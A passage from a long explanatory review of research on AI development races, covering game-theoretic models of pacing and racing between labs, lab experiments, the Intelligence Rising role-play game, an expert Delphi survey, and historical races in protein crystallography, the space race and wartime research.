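In the pacing equilibrium, the follower goes at full speed until it catches up with the leader, which eventually waits for it. The leader gives up its lead in return for lasting restraint, which is hard to reconcile with proposals to slow down and stay ahead. If the leader is already far above the threshold, it may refuse to wait, since a pause would mean a long period without growth while the danger remained. Pacing is therefore easier to start early, before capabilities have gone far past what safety researchers can handle.

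In the model, lowering the hazard can raise the chance of disaster, a form of risk compensation. At the example's hazard of 12 per cent a year, the companies can pace along the threshold and face no danger. If better engineering cuts the hazard to 2 per cent, only racing is stable, and the chance of disaster within ten years rises from zero to about 18 per cent. Faster progress on the threshold has the opposite effect. Raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the cutoffs from 2.5 and 10 per cent to 1 and 4 per cent, so companies will pace at hazards that would previously have made them race. But if the danger grows steadily with distance above the threshold, racing can remain stable no matter how close safety research comes to full speed.

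### Hidden models

AI companies use their newest models internally before they release them. To study this, Fudenberg and Koh added a fixed delay between developing a model and deploying it, during which the rival cannot see it. A company that breaks an understanding to limit its pace can then race in secret for the length of the delay. If the threshold rises at half of full speed and the delay is a year, the company gains the equivalent of six months of full-speed work before its rival can react.

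Their formula gives the longest delay at which pacing can last. With the same growth rates as before and a discount rate of 6 per cent, that is about 22 months if the hazard is 3 per cent a year, but only about four and a half months if it is 2.6 per cent. The delay matters only when the hazard is between the two cutoffs, since pacing fails below the first and can last above the second however long the delay. In that range, independent evaluators inside the companies could help by telling rivals about new models before release.

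Armstrong and colleagues found that information makes races more dangerous, but their model concerns a different use of information. Their teams learn how strong their rivals are and then make one choice, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's companies learn what their rivals are doing and can punish them for it. Fudenberg and Koh's model seems closer to reality, because AI companies make many choices over several years. Still, a company that learned it was only weeks ahead, and had no understanding with its rival, might well respond by cutting its testing.

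### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tried to quantify the harm from racing. His model covers a takeoff period, from AI that can automate the engineering of machine learning to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. Three laboratories each choose how much of their compute to use for making AI more capable. Arriving earlier improves a laboratory's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a disaster at any one laboratory destroys the value of all three.

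Suppose one of three laboratories considers finishing a month later. It would lose 0.25 per cent of its expected value because the reward would come later, and another 2.5 per cent because it would be less likely to win. It will therefore accept the delay only if doing so cuts the risk of disaster by at least 2.75 per cent. Because it controls only a third of that risk, a month's delay by all three laboratories would have to cut the risk by at least 8.25 per cent.

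If a rule binds all three laboratories, a delay doesn't change who wins, and the precautions of all three reduce the hazard. A month's delay is then worth accepting if it cuts the hazard by as little as 0.25 per cent, which is 1/33 of the cut needed without the rule.

| Arrangement | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
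| Two laboratories racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three, with no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

These numbers come from an illustrative scenario, not a forecast. The 18 months and the 75 per cent are starting points taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Gan also chose the strength of the competition so that racing laboratories would spend half their compute on capability research. The other rows are his results, and they depend on these starting points.

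The common rule also comes close to banning capability research for 69 months. Compute doubles every six months in the model, so there is almost 2,900 times as much by the end, yet laboratories use only 0.06 per cent of it for capability research. It is hard to imagine governments or companies agreeing to this, and the version that limits the delay to a year still leaves a 47 per cent chance of disaster.

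One laboratory that restrains itself achieves much less. If it cuts its capability research to 0.06 per cent of its compute, the other two cut theirs from 50 to 35 per cent, and the chance of disaster falls from 75 to 57 per cent. Requiring more safety work does not remove the reason to hurry either. If every laboratory has to spend 25 per cent of its compute on safety instead of 5 per cent, racing laboratories raise their capability research to 75 per cent, the most they can. The chance of disaster falls to 54 per cent, compared with 4 per cent if a common rule on speed also applies. Gan therefore expects that safety audits like those in the White House Accord of September 2026 will not slow the race.

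### Where the calibration breaks down

The scenario requires a takeoff period of at least about 13 months at full speed. If the period is shorter, no strength of competition makes it best for all three laboratories to spend half their compute on capability research. The same total danger is then concentrated in less time, so each month near dangerous systems carries more risk, and getting through the period quickly itself improves safety. Laboratories still race in these shorter takeoffs, spending 95 per cent of their compute on capability research when the takeoff lasts nine or 12 months and competition is as strong as in the main scenario.

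The calibration also fails if the chance of disaster at full speed is below about 12 per cent. Laboratories would then spend more than half their compute on capability research even without a prize for speed, because they want the benefits sooner. Gan cites surveys in which the typical AI researcher puts the risk at 5 to 10 per cent. Those estimates are not about a full-speed takeoff, which should be more dangerous, but they are low enough that the 75 per cent case looks like the top of a range.

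If the risk from racing is 25 per cent, the common rule cuts it to about 4 per cent, a fall of 21 percentage points, compared with 69 when the risk is 75 per cent. Competition for the prize also explains less of the gap between racing and the common rule, an average of 44 per cent instead of 65. Each figure is the average of two calculations that remove the prize at different stages. In the 75 per cent case, removing the prize for speed closes 91 per cent of the gap if it is done first, but only 39 per cent if each laboratory already has to count all the danger it creates. So Gan's claim that the contest is the main cause of racing depends on both the level of danger and the order of the calculation.

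### If every laboratory published everything

Gan finds that full and immediate sharing could slow laboratories to the same pace as a common rule, without anyone having to impose one. If each of the three laboratories publishes every finding about capabilities as soon as it makes it, they all work from the same knowledge. When one does more research, all three arrive earlier by the same amount. Its chance of winning the prize stays at one third, so the prize gives it no reason to hurry.

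Sharing a frontier also changes how much of the danger a laboratory takes into account. With separate frontiers, a laboratory that speeds up gets the full benefit of its own earlier arrival but adds only a third as much danger as if all three had sped up. With a shared frontier, its extra work also has only a third as much effect on everyone's arrival date. The benefit and the danger are then reduced in the same proportion, so the laboratory makes the same choice as the industry would make for all three together.

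Sharing can also reduce effort in a patent race. Reduced effort is a drawback there but a benefit here, because slower work is safer. Openness could therefore be good or bad depending on how dangerous the technology is.

In practice, openness is unlikely to have the full effect. A company that publishes six months late keeps a six-month lead, which in Gan's scenario raises its chance of winning the prize from 33 to 44 per cent. It can also keep its best work private. The model leaves out the possibility that foreign laboratories could use the published findings without publishing their own. Gan also treats disaster as AI that pursues goals its developers never intended. Publication might make deliberate misuse easier, and a model of that danger could produce a different result.

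A more limited exchange may be easier to arrange between rival states. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the follower agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can sometimes enforce itself, because each side would lose something it values by breaking it, but the leader has to keep something worth offering. When the rewards of leading are high, the pact prevents a race only for certain gaps between leader and follower.

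### Who bears the disaster, and whether waiting helps

In all of these models, a disaster harms every competitor, so each has a reason to care about its rivals' safety. How much a competitor cares depends on how much it would lose in a disaster.

The companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model count only their own lost profits. A company's owners can lose no more than the company is worth, however many people a disaster harms. Suppose only one disaster in five would put the companies out of business. In the example with cutoffs of 2.5 and 10 per cent, the companies would then treat a true hazard of 10 per cent a year as 2 per cent, and would race. Laws that made companies pay for damage to others could therefore favour pacing, although no company could pay for a global catastrophe.

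Mutual restraint also requires competitors to agree roughly on how large the danger is. In the main versions of these models, everyone has the same information about it, but actual AI developers disagree: some think disaster is likely and others think the fear is absurd. A company that believes the hazard is tiny would probably race even if its rival were willing to slow down, and the rival might then race too.

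The models differ more in how slower work makes AI safer.

| Model | What reduces the danger |
|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Precautions, which directly lower a team's score |
| Stafford and colleagues | Waiting until a state understands the technology better |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Resources moved from speed to safety |
| Fudenberg and Koh | A threshold that rises at a fixed rate, whatever the companies do |
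| Gan | Safety knowledge that builds up every month |

Fudenberg and Koh's model assumes that safety research continues at the same rate while capabilities stand still, an assumption that favors pausing. But researchers may need advanced models to learn how such models fail. If the threshold rose only when capabilities did, a pause would leave companies just as far above it, and the danger would continue for as long as they waited.

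Gan's results depend heavily on how much safety research reduces the hazard. In his scenario, a year of it cuts the hazard at every later stage by about 64 per cent. If laboratories learned nothing from safety research, waiting would only prolong their exposure, and even a common rule would not slow them down. Gan derives the 64 per cent from the AI Futures Project's judgement that strict safety requirements would reduce the chance of disaster from 75 to about 40 per cent, a reduction he treats as the effect of a 12-month pause. Nobody has measured how much a year of waiting would improve safety.

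## Experiments, role-play exercises and expert surveys

The formal models assume that each competitor works out and makes its best move. People often don't, so researchers have also studied the choices volunteers make in simplified races. In the closest test so far, Fernández Domingos and Han asked pairs of people online to play rival companies. They found some evidence that people drop precautions when a rival does, but their evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than their paper's title suggests.

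### A race for a small bonus

In every round, both players chose between safe development, which took them one step forward, and unsafe development, which took them one and a half. Unsafe development also immediately paid 1.4 units more, whatever the rival did. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player who had taken more steps by the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 each.

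Unsafe development also brought a risk of losing everything earned in the race:

risk of a setback = maximum risk × share of rounds played unsafe

The maximum was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group, and only players who won or tied could suffer a setback. Under these rules a race lasts nine rounds on average. The table shows what a player could expect to earn in a race of that length.

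| Choices over nine rounds | Maximum 10% | Maximum 60% | Maximum 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both players always safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both players always unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| One unsafe move against a rival who is always safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |

At a maximum of 10 per cent, two reckless players did slightly better than two careful ones, so unsafe development was hardly a mistake in that group. At 60 or 90 per cent, players did far better if both stayed careful, but either could raise their own expected earnings by more than two-thirds with a single unsafe move if the other stayed careful.

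Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions before collecting data. They expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, and expected players' general taste for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict how they played. The data supported neither prediction. After the first round, players in both groups chose unsafe development about 56 per cent of the time. When the maximum risk was 90 per cent, a winner who chose unsafe development that often had about an even chance of losing everything.

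The higher maximum may have made so little difference partly because the two groups had almost the same incentive to make a first unsafe move. The table shows that such a move against a careful rival is worth 103 units in one group and 99 in the other.

Players in the 10 per cent group chose unsafe development more often, 64 per cent of the time. Fernández Domingos and Han added this group later, after people had behaved differently from their original model. South Africans made up 69 per cent of it, compared with 23 per cent of the 60 per cent group. The difference in behaviour is statistically significant in a simple comparison, but not in regressions that control for nationality and other characteristics. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that people respond to even a large change in risk.

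### What the players reacted to

When the predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. A new experiment would have to confirm any pattern found this way, because a researcher who tries enough comparisons will find some that look significant by chance.

The clearest pattern is that players tended to choose unsafe development after their opponent did. In the fullest regression, an unsafe move by the opponent multiplies the odds of an unsafe reply by about 1.8 (coefficient 0.607). A player otherwise equally likely to choose either option would then choose unsafe development about 65 per cent of the time. In the type of regression that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance, which allows for some pairs being less careful than others throughout the race, the odds rise only 1.3 times and the effect narrowly misses the usual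 standard of significance (*p* = 0.057).

The evidence on falling behind is weaker. Fernández Domingos and Han ran two full regressions, differing only in whether they controlled for a player's first move. Being further ahead was associated with safer play in both, but the association was statistically significant only in the one with that control (*p* = 0.048, against 0.113). Even that estimate applies only after a round in which both players chose safe development. After a round in which a player chose unsafe development, players who were further ahead were more likely to choose it again.

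The rules of the game also make a player's position in the race hard to interpret. Both players move in every round, so a player can get ahead only by choosing unsafe development more often than the rival. Winners did play unsafe more than losers on average, but this follows from the rules and is not evidence of how people behave under pressure.

A player who was sure to lose could also collect the extra 1.4 units a round without danger, because losers never suffered setbacks. Falling behind therefore made recklessness less risky, which may account for part of the effect. An AI company in second place has no such protection, because an accident could ruin it and perhaps other people too.

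The most serious limitation, which Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge, is that every player had a rival and the same prize to compete for. Without a comparison group of people playing alone, the experiment cannot show that rivalry made anyone less careful. The extra pay for unsafe development might have tempted a lone player as well.

The volunteers, who could earn a bonus of at most £5, also differ greatly from a company with investors, lawyers and a safety team. After every round, they saw each other's choices, progress and accumulated risk, while AI companies see much less of what their rivals do. If company leaders do copy a rival's lack of caution, they probably copy what they can observe, such as an early release, more than what they can't, such as how long the rival spent on testing.

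### Experiments with and without competition

Leonid Tiokhin and Maxime Derex (2019) compared people who faced competition with people who didn't in *Competition for Novelty Reduces Information Sampling in a Research Game*. Players chose how much data to collect before guessing the answer to a question. Those who risked being scooped by a competitor guessed with less data and were less accurate. In another version, players had to solve arithmetic problems to get their data, and Tiokhin and Derex found no clear evidence that competition made them solve the problems faster.

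Competition seems to have saved time by making people check less, without making them work harder, so the result bears on speed as well as safety. By contrast, Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues found in a laboratory experiment that competition led evenly matched participants to invest more in research. The results may differ because the participants had different options. People who can only invest in more research will respond to a rival that way, but people who can also cut corners, as AI developers can, may find that easier.

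A wrong guess in a game is a mild failure, and the players were not researchers. Hill and Stein ran a survey experiment with working scientists, who are more like the staff of an AI laboratory.

Economists have also run many experiments with tournaments, in which people's pay depends on how they rank. Fernández Domingos and Han summarise this work and report that people often take more risks when they have little chance of winning or when the winner takes most of the money. These findings fit the idea of a desperate follower better than the two researchers' own results do. But the size of the effect depends on the contest's rules and the participants, including whether they won or lost earlier contests.

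Few of these tournaments resemble a technological race, in which people make many moves and can see the gap between them widen or close. Daniel Zizzo's patent-race experiment of 2002 is an exception, because its players competed over repeated rounds with uncertain progress. The tournament results suggest that the pressure to gamble is strongest when second place is worth nothing. In AI, second place still brings rewards, so the pressure should be weaker.

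### Playing governments and companies

Role-play exercises are less controlled than experiments, but they can model a more complex contest, with governments, spies and treaties. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of a game called Intelligence Rising, played between September 2020 and July 2024. Two teams usually play the American and Chinese governments, and two play technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. In each turn, which covers two years, a team chooses two actions of any kind and decides which AI research to fund, and it can keep these choices secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, often using dice.

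The game leads up to AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Any team that deploys such a system has to pass a safety check, which also depends on dice, and earlier safety research improves the odds of passing.

Most sessions had eight to 12 players, and most of the players knew more about AI than the general public. In at least ten sessions, more than half of them worked in AI development or governance. AI companies arranged four of the sessions, and five took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, where many people are worried about AI.

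When research was public, the companies almost always raced each other. Company teams told governments how important safety was, but often neglected it themselves until near the end. No team delayed deploying the final system because of immediate safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered this choice in almost every session.

These sessions seem to count against Aschenbrenner's argument that a leader will use its lead for safety, especially since so many of the players cared about safety, but they rarely tested a comfortable lead. Several teams often reached the final technology together on the last turn, when a team that held back would give up its chance of winning and have no later turn in which to benefit from its caution.

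Some teams did pause before the final stage of development, and those sessions often avoided a catastrophe. This is consistent with Fudenberg and Koh's result that restraint is easier to start early. In the few sessions where governments agreed to slow down or to develop the final system jointly, at least one party usually cheated. The rules may have influenced this too, because the facilitator could ask each party in secret whether it wanted to comply or defect, which made players consider cheating when they might never have thought of it themselves.

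Attacks on a rival were common in the game, but the formal models mostly leave them out. Stealing model weights or research secrets was one of the most frequent moves. In quite a few sessions, the trailing side attacked the leader to stop it from deploying its system. In about a third of the most recent sessions, China moved against Taiwan mainly because of competition for chips, and its forces seized the island's chip factories. The loss of chips slowed AI research but did not stop it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that running the game has made them much more worried about war over AI, which is one of the dangers Rendall and colleagues describe.

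Players portrayed the Chinese government as at least as careful about safety as the American one, and the companies as less careful than either government. This is poor evidence about China, because 28 of the 43 sessions took place in Britain or the United States and none in China, so the portrayal mainly reflects what Western players expect. The portrayal of companies has the same problem, since someone who believes that technology companies are hypocritical about safety will probably play one that way.

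### How much of the race is in the rules

Gruetzemacher and colleagues meant the game mainly for teaching, and they built much of the pressure to race into it. They set up race-like conditions and gave each team its own way to win. They designed the game so that companies would race ahead and leave governments to deal with the problems, unless governments acted early. They also made AI advance faster in the game than they expected it to in reality, although they say the real pace turned out to be closer to the game's than to their estimates.

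The finding that companies raced and governments reacted slowly is therefore not very informative. The players' refusal to delay at the end is more informative, because the rules allowed them to delay.

The findings come from the memories of three facilitators, who also helped design the game, judged the players' moves and wrote the paper. They filled in a standard report for only 17 of the 43 sessions. They mostly describe patterns as "common" or "usual" without counting them, so readers cannot tell how often a runner-up attacked or a treaty collapsed.

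They also left out sessions that used a newer version of the game, which gave players a set of policies drawn from research on governing advanced AI. Comparing the two versions would have been the closest thing to an experiment possible with the game, and could have shown whether better policy options help governments act faster.

Role-play can reveal possibilities that a model with two or three variables leaves out. An official who has watched a treaty collapse in an exercise over a suspected theft may pay more attention to verification and computer security. But 43 sessions with the same designers and similar players can't show how likely such events are in a real race.

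### What a panel of experts believes

Expert surveys are even less direct, since they record what people think would happen. The largest recent one to cover competition is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a Delphi study in which experts give their ratings, read each other's anonymous ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries took part, and 214 completed all three rounds. They judged 24 risks over the following five years, rating only those they said they knew about.

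Competitive dynamics came out among the five most severe.

| Risk | Severity, out of 5 | Chance of catastrophe, current practices | With pragmatic precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

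The severity scores are nearly equal. Because a "catastrophe" could be anything from a $100 billion financial loss to a threat to human survival, experts who gave similar scores may have had very different events in mind.

The ranking has a more basic flaw as evidence on whether racing makes AI less safe. Saeri and colleagues defined competitive dynamics for the panel as a race that increases the risk of developers releasing "unsafe and error-prone systems". This definition assumes that racing makes AI less safe, so the experts were judging how much harm would result. An expert who doubted that assumption could express this only by giving a low rating.

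The categories also overlap. One expert raised their ratings after reading other people's comments, reasoning that many kinds of severe disaster could start with companies cutting corners to keep up. Such a disaster might count under both competitive dynamics and dangerous capabilities.

With precautions, the experts' estimate for competitive dynamics fell by more than half, a larger proportion than for dangerous capabilities or for weapons and cyberattacks. One expert argued that companies could easily reduce the competitive pressure, for example by setting up a jointly owned insurer that would police its members and set minimum standards, but was less sure about rivalry between countries.

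This optimism is hard to interpret because Saeri and colleagues described the precautions only as "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts by organisations and governments. An expert who imagined every leading company joining these efforts had already assumed that much of the competition was absent, whereas the formal models suggest that getting everyone to join is the difficult part.

### Who was on the panel

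Saeri and colleagues recruited experts through a database of authors and conference-goers, recommendations from other participants, professional networks and a public self-nomination form. Of the 826 people they invited through the database and recommendations, 163 completed the survey. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk or governance. People who choose that kind of work and volunteer for a survey about it are probably more worried than AI researchers in general.

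Only 68 of the 272 experts said they knew about competitive dynamics. When the whole panel chose the three risks that concerned them most, competitive dynamics was not among the five chosen most often. People who study racing may understand its dangers better than their colleagues, or they may have chosen the subject because they already thought it dangerous.

Few of the experts could observe a race from inside an AI company or government. Among those who gave their type of employer, nine worked at a frontier AI company, 12 for a government and 102 at universities. Almost four-fifths of those who gave a region came from North America or Europe, so the panel provides little evidence about how Chinese companies or officials respond to competition.

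The survey is not fully independent of the other research. Saeri led the discussions in which the facilitators of Intelligence Rising agreed on their findings. Han, who co-wrote the race experiment, and Ó hÉigeartaigh, who disputes that China is racing, are among the survey's more than 180 listed authors, many of whom served on the panel. The agreement between these studies therefore partly reflects a small community whose members read and work with each other, though this doesn't make the results wrong.

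Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists often rate extreme outcomes as much more likely than forecasters with a record of accuracy do. The 16.6 per cent estimate is therefore better evidence of how worried these experts were in late 2025 than of how likely a catastrophe is.

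## What earlier scientific and technological races did to speed and quality

Earlier races put careers, budgets and sometimes lives at stake, unlike games and surveys. The best evidence comes from structural biology, where scientists compete to publish a protein's shape first. Hill and Stein studied more than 20,000 protein-structure projects and found that scientists finished the most promising ones sooner but did lower-quality work on them.

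### Racing to publish a protein

A protein is a chain that folds into a shape that helps determine what it does. To work out the shape, scientists usually grow crystals of the protein, fire X-rays at them and fit a three-dimensional model to the resulting pattern. Most journals will not publish the result until the team has uploaded it to the Protein Data Bank, a public archive.

This archive lets economists measure competition, timing and quality, which are hidden in most fields. Each project has one right answer, so two teams working on the same protein are clearly in the same race. The archive records when a team collected its X-ray data, when it uploaded its model and when the model became public. Software scores every structure on the resolution of the X-ray data, how well the model predicts data the scientists set aside, and how many of the protein's joints bend at implausible angles.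 In other fields, the nearest thing to a quality score is often a citation count, and a careless paper on an important question may get more citations than a careful paper on an obscure one.

The theory behind the study is simple. Ignoring the cost of delay itself, a scientist's expected reward is:

potential of the project × quality of the work × expected share of the credit

Working longer improves the quality of the research, but it also raises the chance that another team publishes first, which leaves the slower team with less of the credit. Important proteins attract more teams, so the risk of being beaten is greatest for them. The theory therefore predicts that scientists will rush the most important work the most.

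To test this, Hill and Stein used facts that scientists could know before they started, such as the organism the protein came from and how many papers already discussed it, to predict how many citations each structure would get. The prediction is a rough measure of a project's potential, since it explains only about 18 per cent of the variation in actual citation rankings. Projects at the 90th percentile of potential were about 60 per cent more likely to end in a race than projects at the 10th, although races were uncommon at both levels (roughly 10 per cent of projects against 6). Teams on the high-potential projects also took about two and a half months less to get from X-ray data to a finished structure, out of a usual 1.8 years. The quality of their structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower, equivalent to a drop from the middle of the ranking to around the 24th percentile.

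### Whether competition was the cause

Differences in how hard proteins are to solve seem to explain little of the gap in quality between important proteins and others. When Hill and Stein controlled for protein size, a good predictor of difficulty, the gap shrank by only a tenth. Individual scientists also did worse work on their high-potential projects than on their others, so the result does not come from careless scientists choosing fashionable subjects.

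Structural-genomics groups provide a better check. Governments fund them to solve a wide variety of proteins so that later structures become easier to find. These groups have much less interest in being first, and they publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures, compared with more than four-fifths for other laboratories. The quality of their work fell much less on high-potential proteins than other laboratories' did, though it should have fallen just as much if those proteins were harder for everyone. The groups also spent slightly longer on them. Subtracting the groups' pattern from the other laboratories' leaves a smaller effect on quality and a larger one on speed.

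| Comparison | Time saved | Change in quality |
|---|---|---|
| High-potential projects against low-potential ones | About 2.5 months | 0.7 standard deviations lower |
| The same, after subtracting the pattern in structural-genomics groups | Over 4 months | 0.4 standard deviations lower |
| Human proteins against those of other organisms | About 2 months | 0.2 standard deviations lower |

The middle row is probably the best estimate. It may be too low, because the publicly funded groups publish some papers and may race a little themselves. The last row uses the fact that human proteins attract more competition because they are more useful in medicine, but are no more complex than other proteins. All three time estimates are less certain than the quality estimates, because the archive does not record how long scientists spent growing crystals, which can be the slowest part of the work.

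The publicly funded groups also took over a year less than other laboratories, on average, to release a structure once they had the X-ray data. Their proteins were somewhat simpler, and the groups often released the data without writing a paper. Still, the example suggests that scientists can work quickly without a rival, and that waiting to get credit for a result can delay its release by more time than racing for that credit saves.

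Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment that randomly varied what 309 structural biologists read about a hypothetical project. Those who read that a rival was probably working on the same project said they would finish in 11 months, compared with 17 months for those who read that they almost certainly had no rival. The first group also planned slightly fewer checks, scoring 3.4 per cent lower on an index of six precautions, such as repeating key experiments and reviewing code. The drop was between 5 and 10 per cent for the two most substantial precautions, repeating the main experiment and running additional ones.

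The random assignment makes the survey good evidence about cause, but it records only intentions, and about a tenth of the scientists contacted replied. The economists put the same questions to more than 8,000 scientists in fields from ecology to physics. Competition shortened the planned work in every field and reduced the planned checks in nearly all. Tiokhin and Derex's players also checked less when they had competitors, so the results of the game and the survey are consistent with the records of real work.

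The study estimates how long a team took once it had its X-ray data, not how much sooner the whole field got its answers. Competition for a protein may also have drawn in teams that would otherwise have worked on something else, which could have sped up one discovery and delayed another.

### Repairing rushed work

Rushed protein structures can be too poor to use in drug design. Designing a drug to fit a protein usually requires a detailed structure, and between 35 and 45 per cent of structures from ordinary laboratories fail one or other of the usual standards. But scientists often solve the same protein again. When Hill and Stein replaced each first version with the best later one, they recovered about 75 per cent of the quality lost to racing.

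Improving a poor structure was slow and expensive. It usually requires new crystals and a new experiment, so the second team has to repeat most of the first team's work. The first improvement took an average of 3.1 years to appear, and the best version took 4.1. If the first team had spent another four months on its structure, other scientists might have had a good one years earlier.

The economists estimate that this repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since the archive opened in 1971. The lower figure is based on about 19,000 repeated structures at $80,000 each, and the upper one on about 55,000 at $160,000. The upper figure counts every repeated structure, although scientists probably repeated some for reasons other than a poor first version. The lower figure, which is half the cost of the Human Genome Project, seems safer because it counts only repeats that improved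 on the original in every respect.

Developers can repair some AI errors in much the same way. If a chatbot gives bad medical advice, its developer can correct the model, or withdraw it within hours if it runs on the developer's own servers. Repair may even be cheaper than in biology, because the developer does not always have to train a new model from scratch.

Other errors are permanent. A developer cannot recall model weights that people have already downloaded, or undo an attack that its model helped someone carry out. Repair also depends on noticing the problem. A biologist can look up the quality of a protein structure before relying on it, but hospitals and governments have no comparable score for the safety of an AI model. A poor protein structure does little harm before someone improves it, whereas a flawed AI agent may be acting for thousands of customers in the meantime. The protein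 study is therefore good evidence that rivalry lowers quality, but it provides very little evidence about the kind of irreversible disaster in the formal models.

### What second place costs

How much scientists rush should depend on how much they lose by coming second. Hill and Stein (2023), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, measured this loss using 1,611 races in which both teams had uploaded their structures before either became public. The losers had finished their work independently, so the difference in how the two papers fared is mostly the effect of coming second.

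Being beaten to publication harmed teams less than scientists believe. Losing teams were only 2.6 per cent less likely to publish at all, though they were 20 per cent less likely to get into one of the ten leading journals. They received 21 per cent fewer citations than the winners, or 44 per cent of the two papers' total, whereas a sample of 915 structural biologists expected a loser to receive 59 per cent fewer. The biologists also put the chance of being beaten between submission and publication at 25 per cent, when it was about 3 per cent.

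A mistake of this size could make a team rush. Suppose two evenly matched teams are almost finished, and another month would improve a team's work by 2 per cent but cut its chance of winning from 50 to 45 per cent.

| How the credit is split | Expected credit lost by waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes everything | 10% | Publish now |
| 71% to 29%, as scientists expect | 4% | Publish now |
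| 56% to 44%, as in the real races | 1% | Take the month |

In this example, the usual beliefs would lead a team to skip an extra month that it would take if it knew the true rewards. Leaders of AI companies could be making a similar mistake, since talk of a race encourages them to think that second place is worth nothing. Nobody has measured the penalty for second place in AI this carefully, and it could be larger than in this example.

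Scooped scientists received 17 per cent fewer citations to their later work, and novices received 32 per cent fewer. A well-known laboratory that beat an obscure one received 66 per cent of the citations for the discovery, while an obscure laboratory that beat a well-known one received only 47 per cent. An unknown team may therefore have less to gain by winning than a famous one.

Teams that lost earlier, after collecting data but before uploading a structure, often adapted. They took 1.3 years longer than teams beaten at the last moment, added more structures, wrote more about what the protein does, and were more likely to use the winner's structure as a starting point. This form of fast-following is one reason a team that falls behind in science need not quit, although laggards do quit in some patent-race models.

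Hill and Stein describe an informal rule that structural biologists once used to avoid these races. When a team announced it had grown crystals of a protein, others left that protein alone. Several teams could still compete to grow the crystals, the stage where luck matters most and extra attempts are useful, and the successful team could then build its model without competition. The rule broke down as the field grew and unsolved proteins became scarcer, and biologists now tend to keep their projects secret. Some journals have since tried to reduce the penalty for coming second by promising to judge scooped papers on their merits.

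### The race to the Moon

Governments compete for prestige and military power as well as discoveries, and they can spend far more than a laboratory. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957, the United States created its space agency, NASA. In May 1961 President Kennedy set the easily checked target of landing a man on the Moon and bringing him home before the decade ended. NASA's budget then grew from about $7 billion in 1961 to $51 billion in 1966, in 2021 dollars, according to the working-paper version of Kantor and Whalley's *Moonshot* (2023). At its peak, the space programme employed more than 400,000 people, most of them through contractors. Apollo 11 landed in July 1969, five months before the deadline.

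Congress very probably would not have funded the Apollo program without a Soviet rival, so the rivalry almost certainly brought the Moon landing forward. Nobody knows by how many years, because there is no comparable American program without a rival to measure it against.

Economists know more about whether the spending made American industry more productive. This is hard to measure because NASA chose the most capable companies, which would probably have grown anyway. Kantor and Whalley (2025), in *Moonshot*, addressed this by using declassified CIA reports on Soviet space technology, which described what a country needed to reach space regardless of which American companies NASA preferred. They searched American patents from before 1958 for the same technologies to identify which industries in which counties had been doing relevant work before the race began. They then compared the growth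 of those industries with that of others, up to 1992.

Employment, output and capital in the favoured industries grew by 35 to 50 per cent relative to the others, Kantor says in the American Economic Association's *Technological spillovers* (2025). Other industries in the same counties did not benefit, nor did neighbouring counties. Companies mostly became bigger, with little sign that they became more productive. A dollar of NASA spending raised local output by about 30 cents. The usual estimate for general government spending is 60 to 80 cents, according to Florida State University's *FSU Researcher Provides New Insight Into Economic Outcomes*.

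The 30-cent figure is less certain than the finding about productivity. The 2023 working paper estimated $1.60, but it also found no sign that new technology had spread to neighbouring companies. Both versions cover only manufacturing in large urban counties, and the working paper notes that they miss any benefits from research at universities or NASA's own centres. Comparing places would also miss any gain that reached all of them at once, such as cheaper electronics.

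The space race seems to have reached its goal sooner without raising productivity. Kantor's explanation is that engineers combined existing ideas and "sped up" their development without adding much to basic knowledge. A government that wants a specific result by a specific date may therefore get it from a race, but it should not count on wider benefits. Kantor and Whalley could not test whether the same would be true of AI. A Moon rocket has few other uses, but many industries can use a better AI model, so developing one sooner could raise productivity directly.

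### War and defence research

The Second World War had more lasting effects on research. The US Office of Scientific Research and Development spent roughly half a billion dollars, at the prices of the time, on more than 2,000 contracts for work such as radar and the mass production of penicillin. In *America, Jump-Started* (2023), the economists Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat compared places and technologies that received more of this support with those that received less. The places with more wartime research patented more in the same fields until at least the 1970s, 25 years after the funding ended, and gained more high-technology companies and jobs.

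The contrast with the space race may come from the kind of research, since radar work taught engineers a great deal about electronics, which had many civilian uses. But the results conflict less than they seem to, because Gross and Sampat measured patents, companies and jobs, while Kantor and Whalley measured productivity. Some of the growth in the favoured places may also have come from inventors who would otherwise have worked elsewhere.

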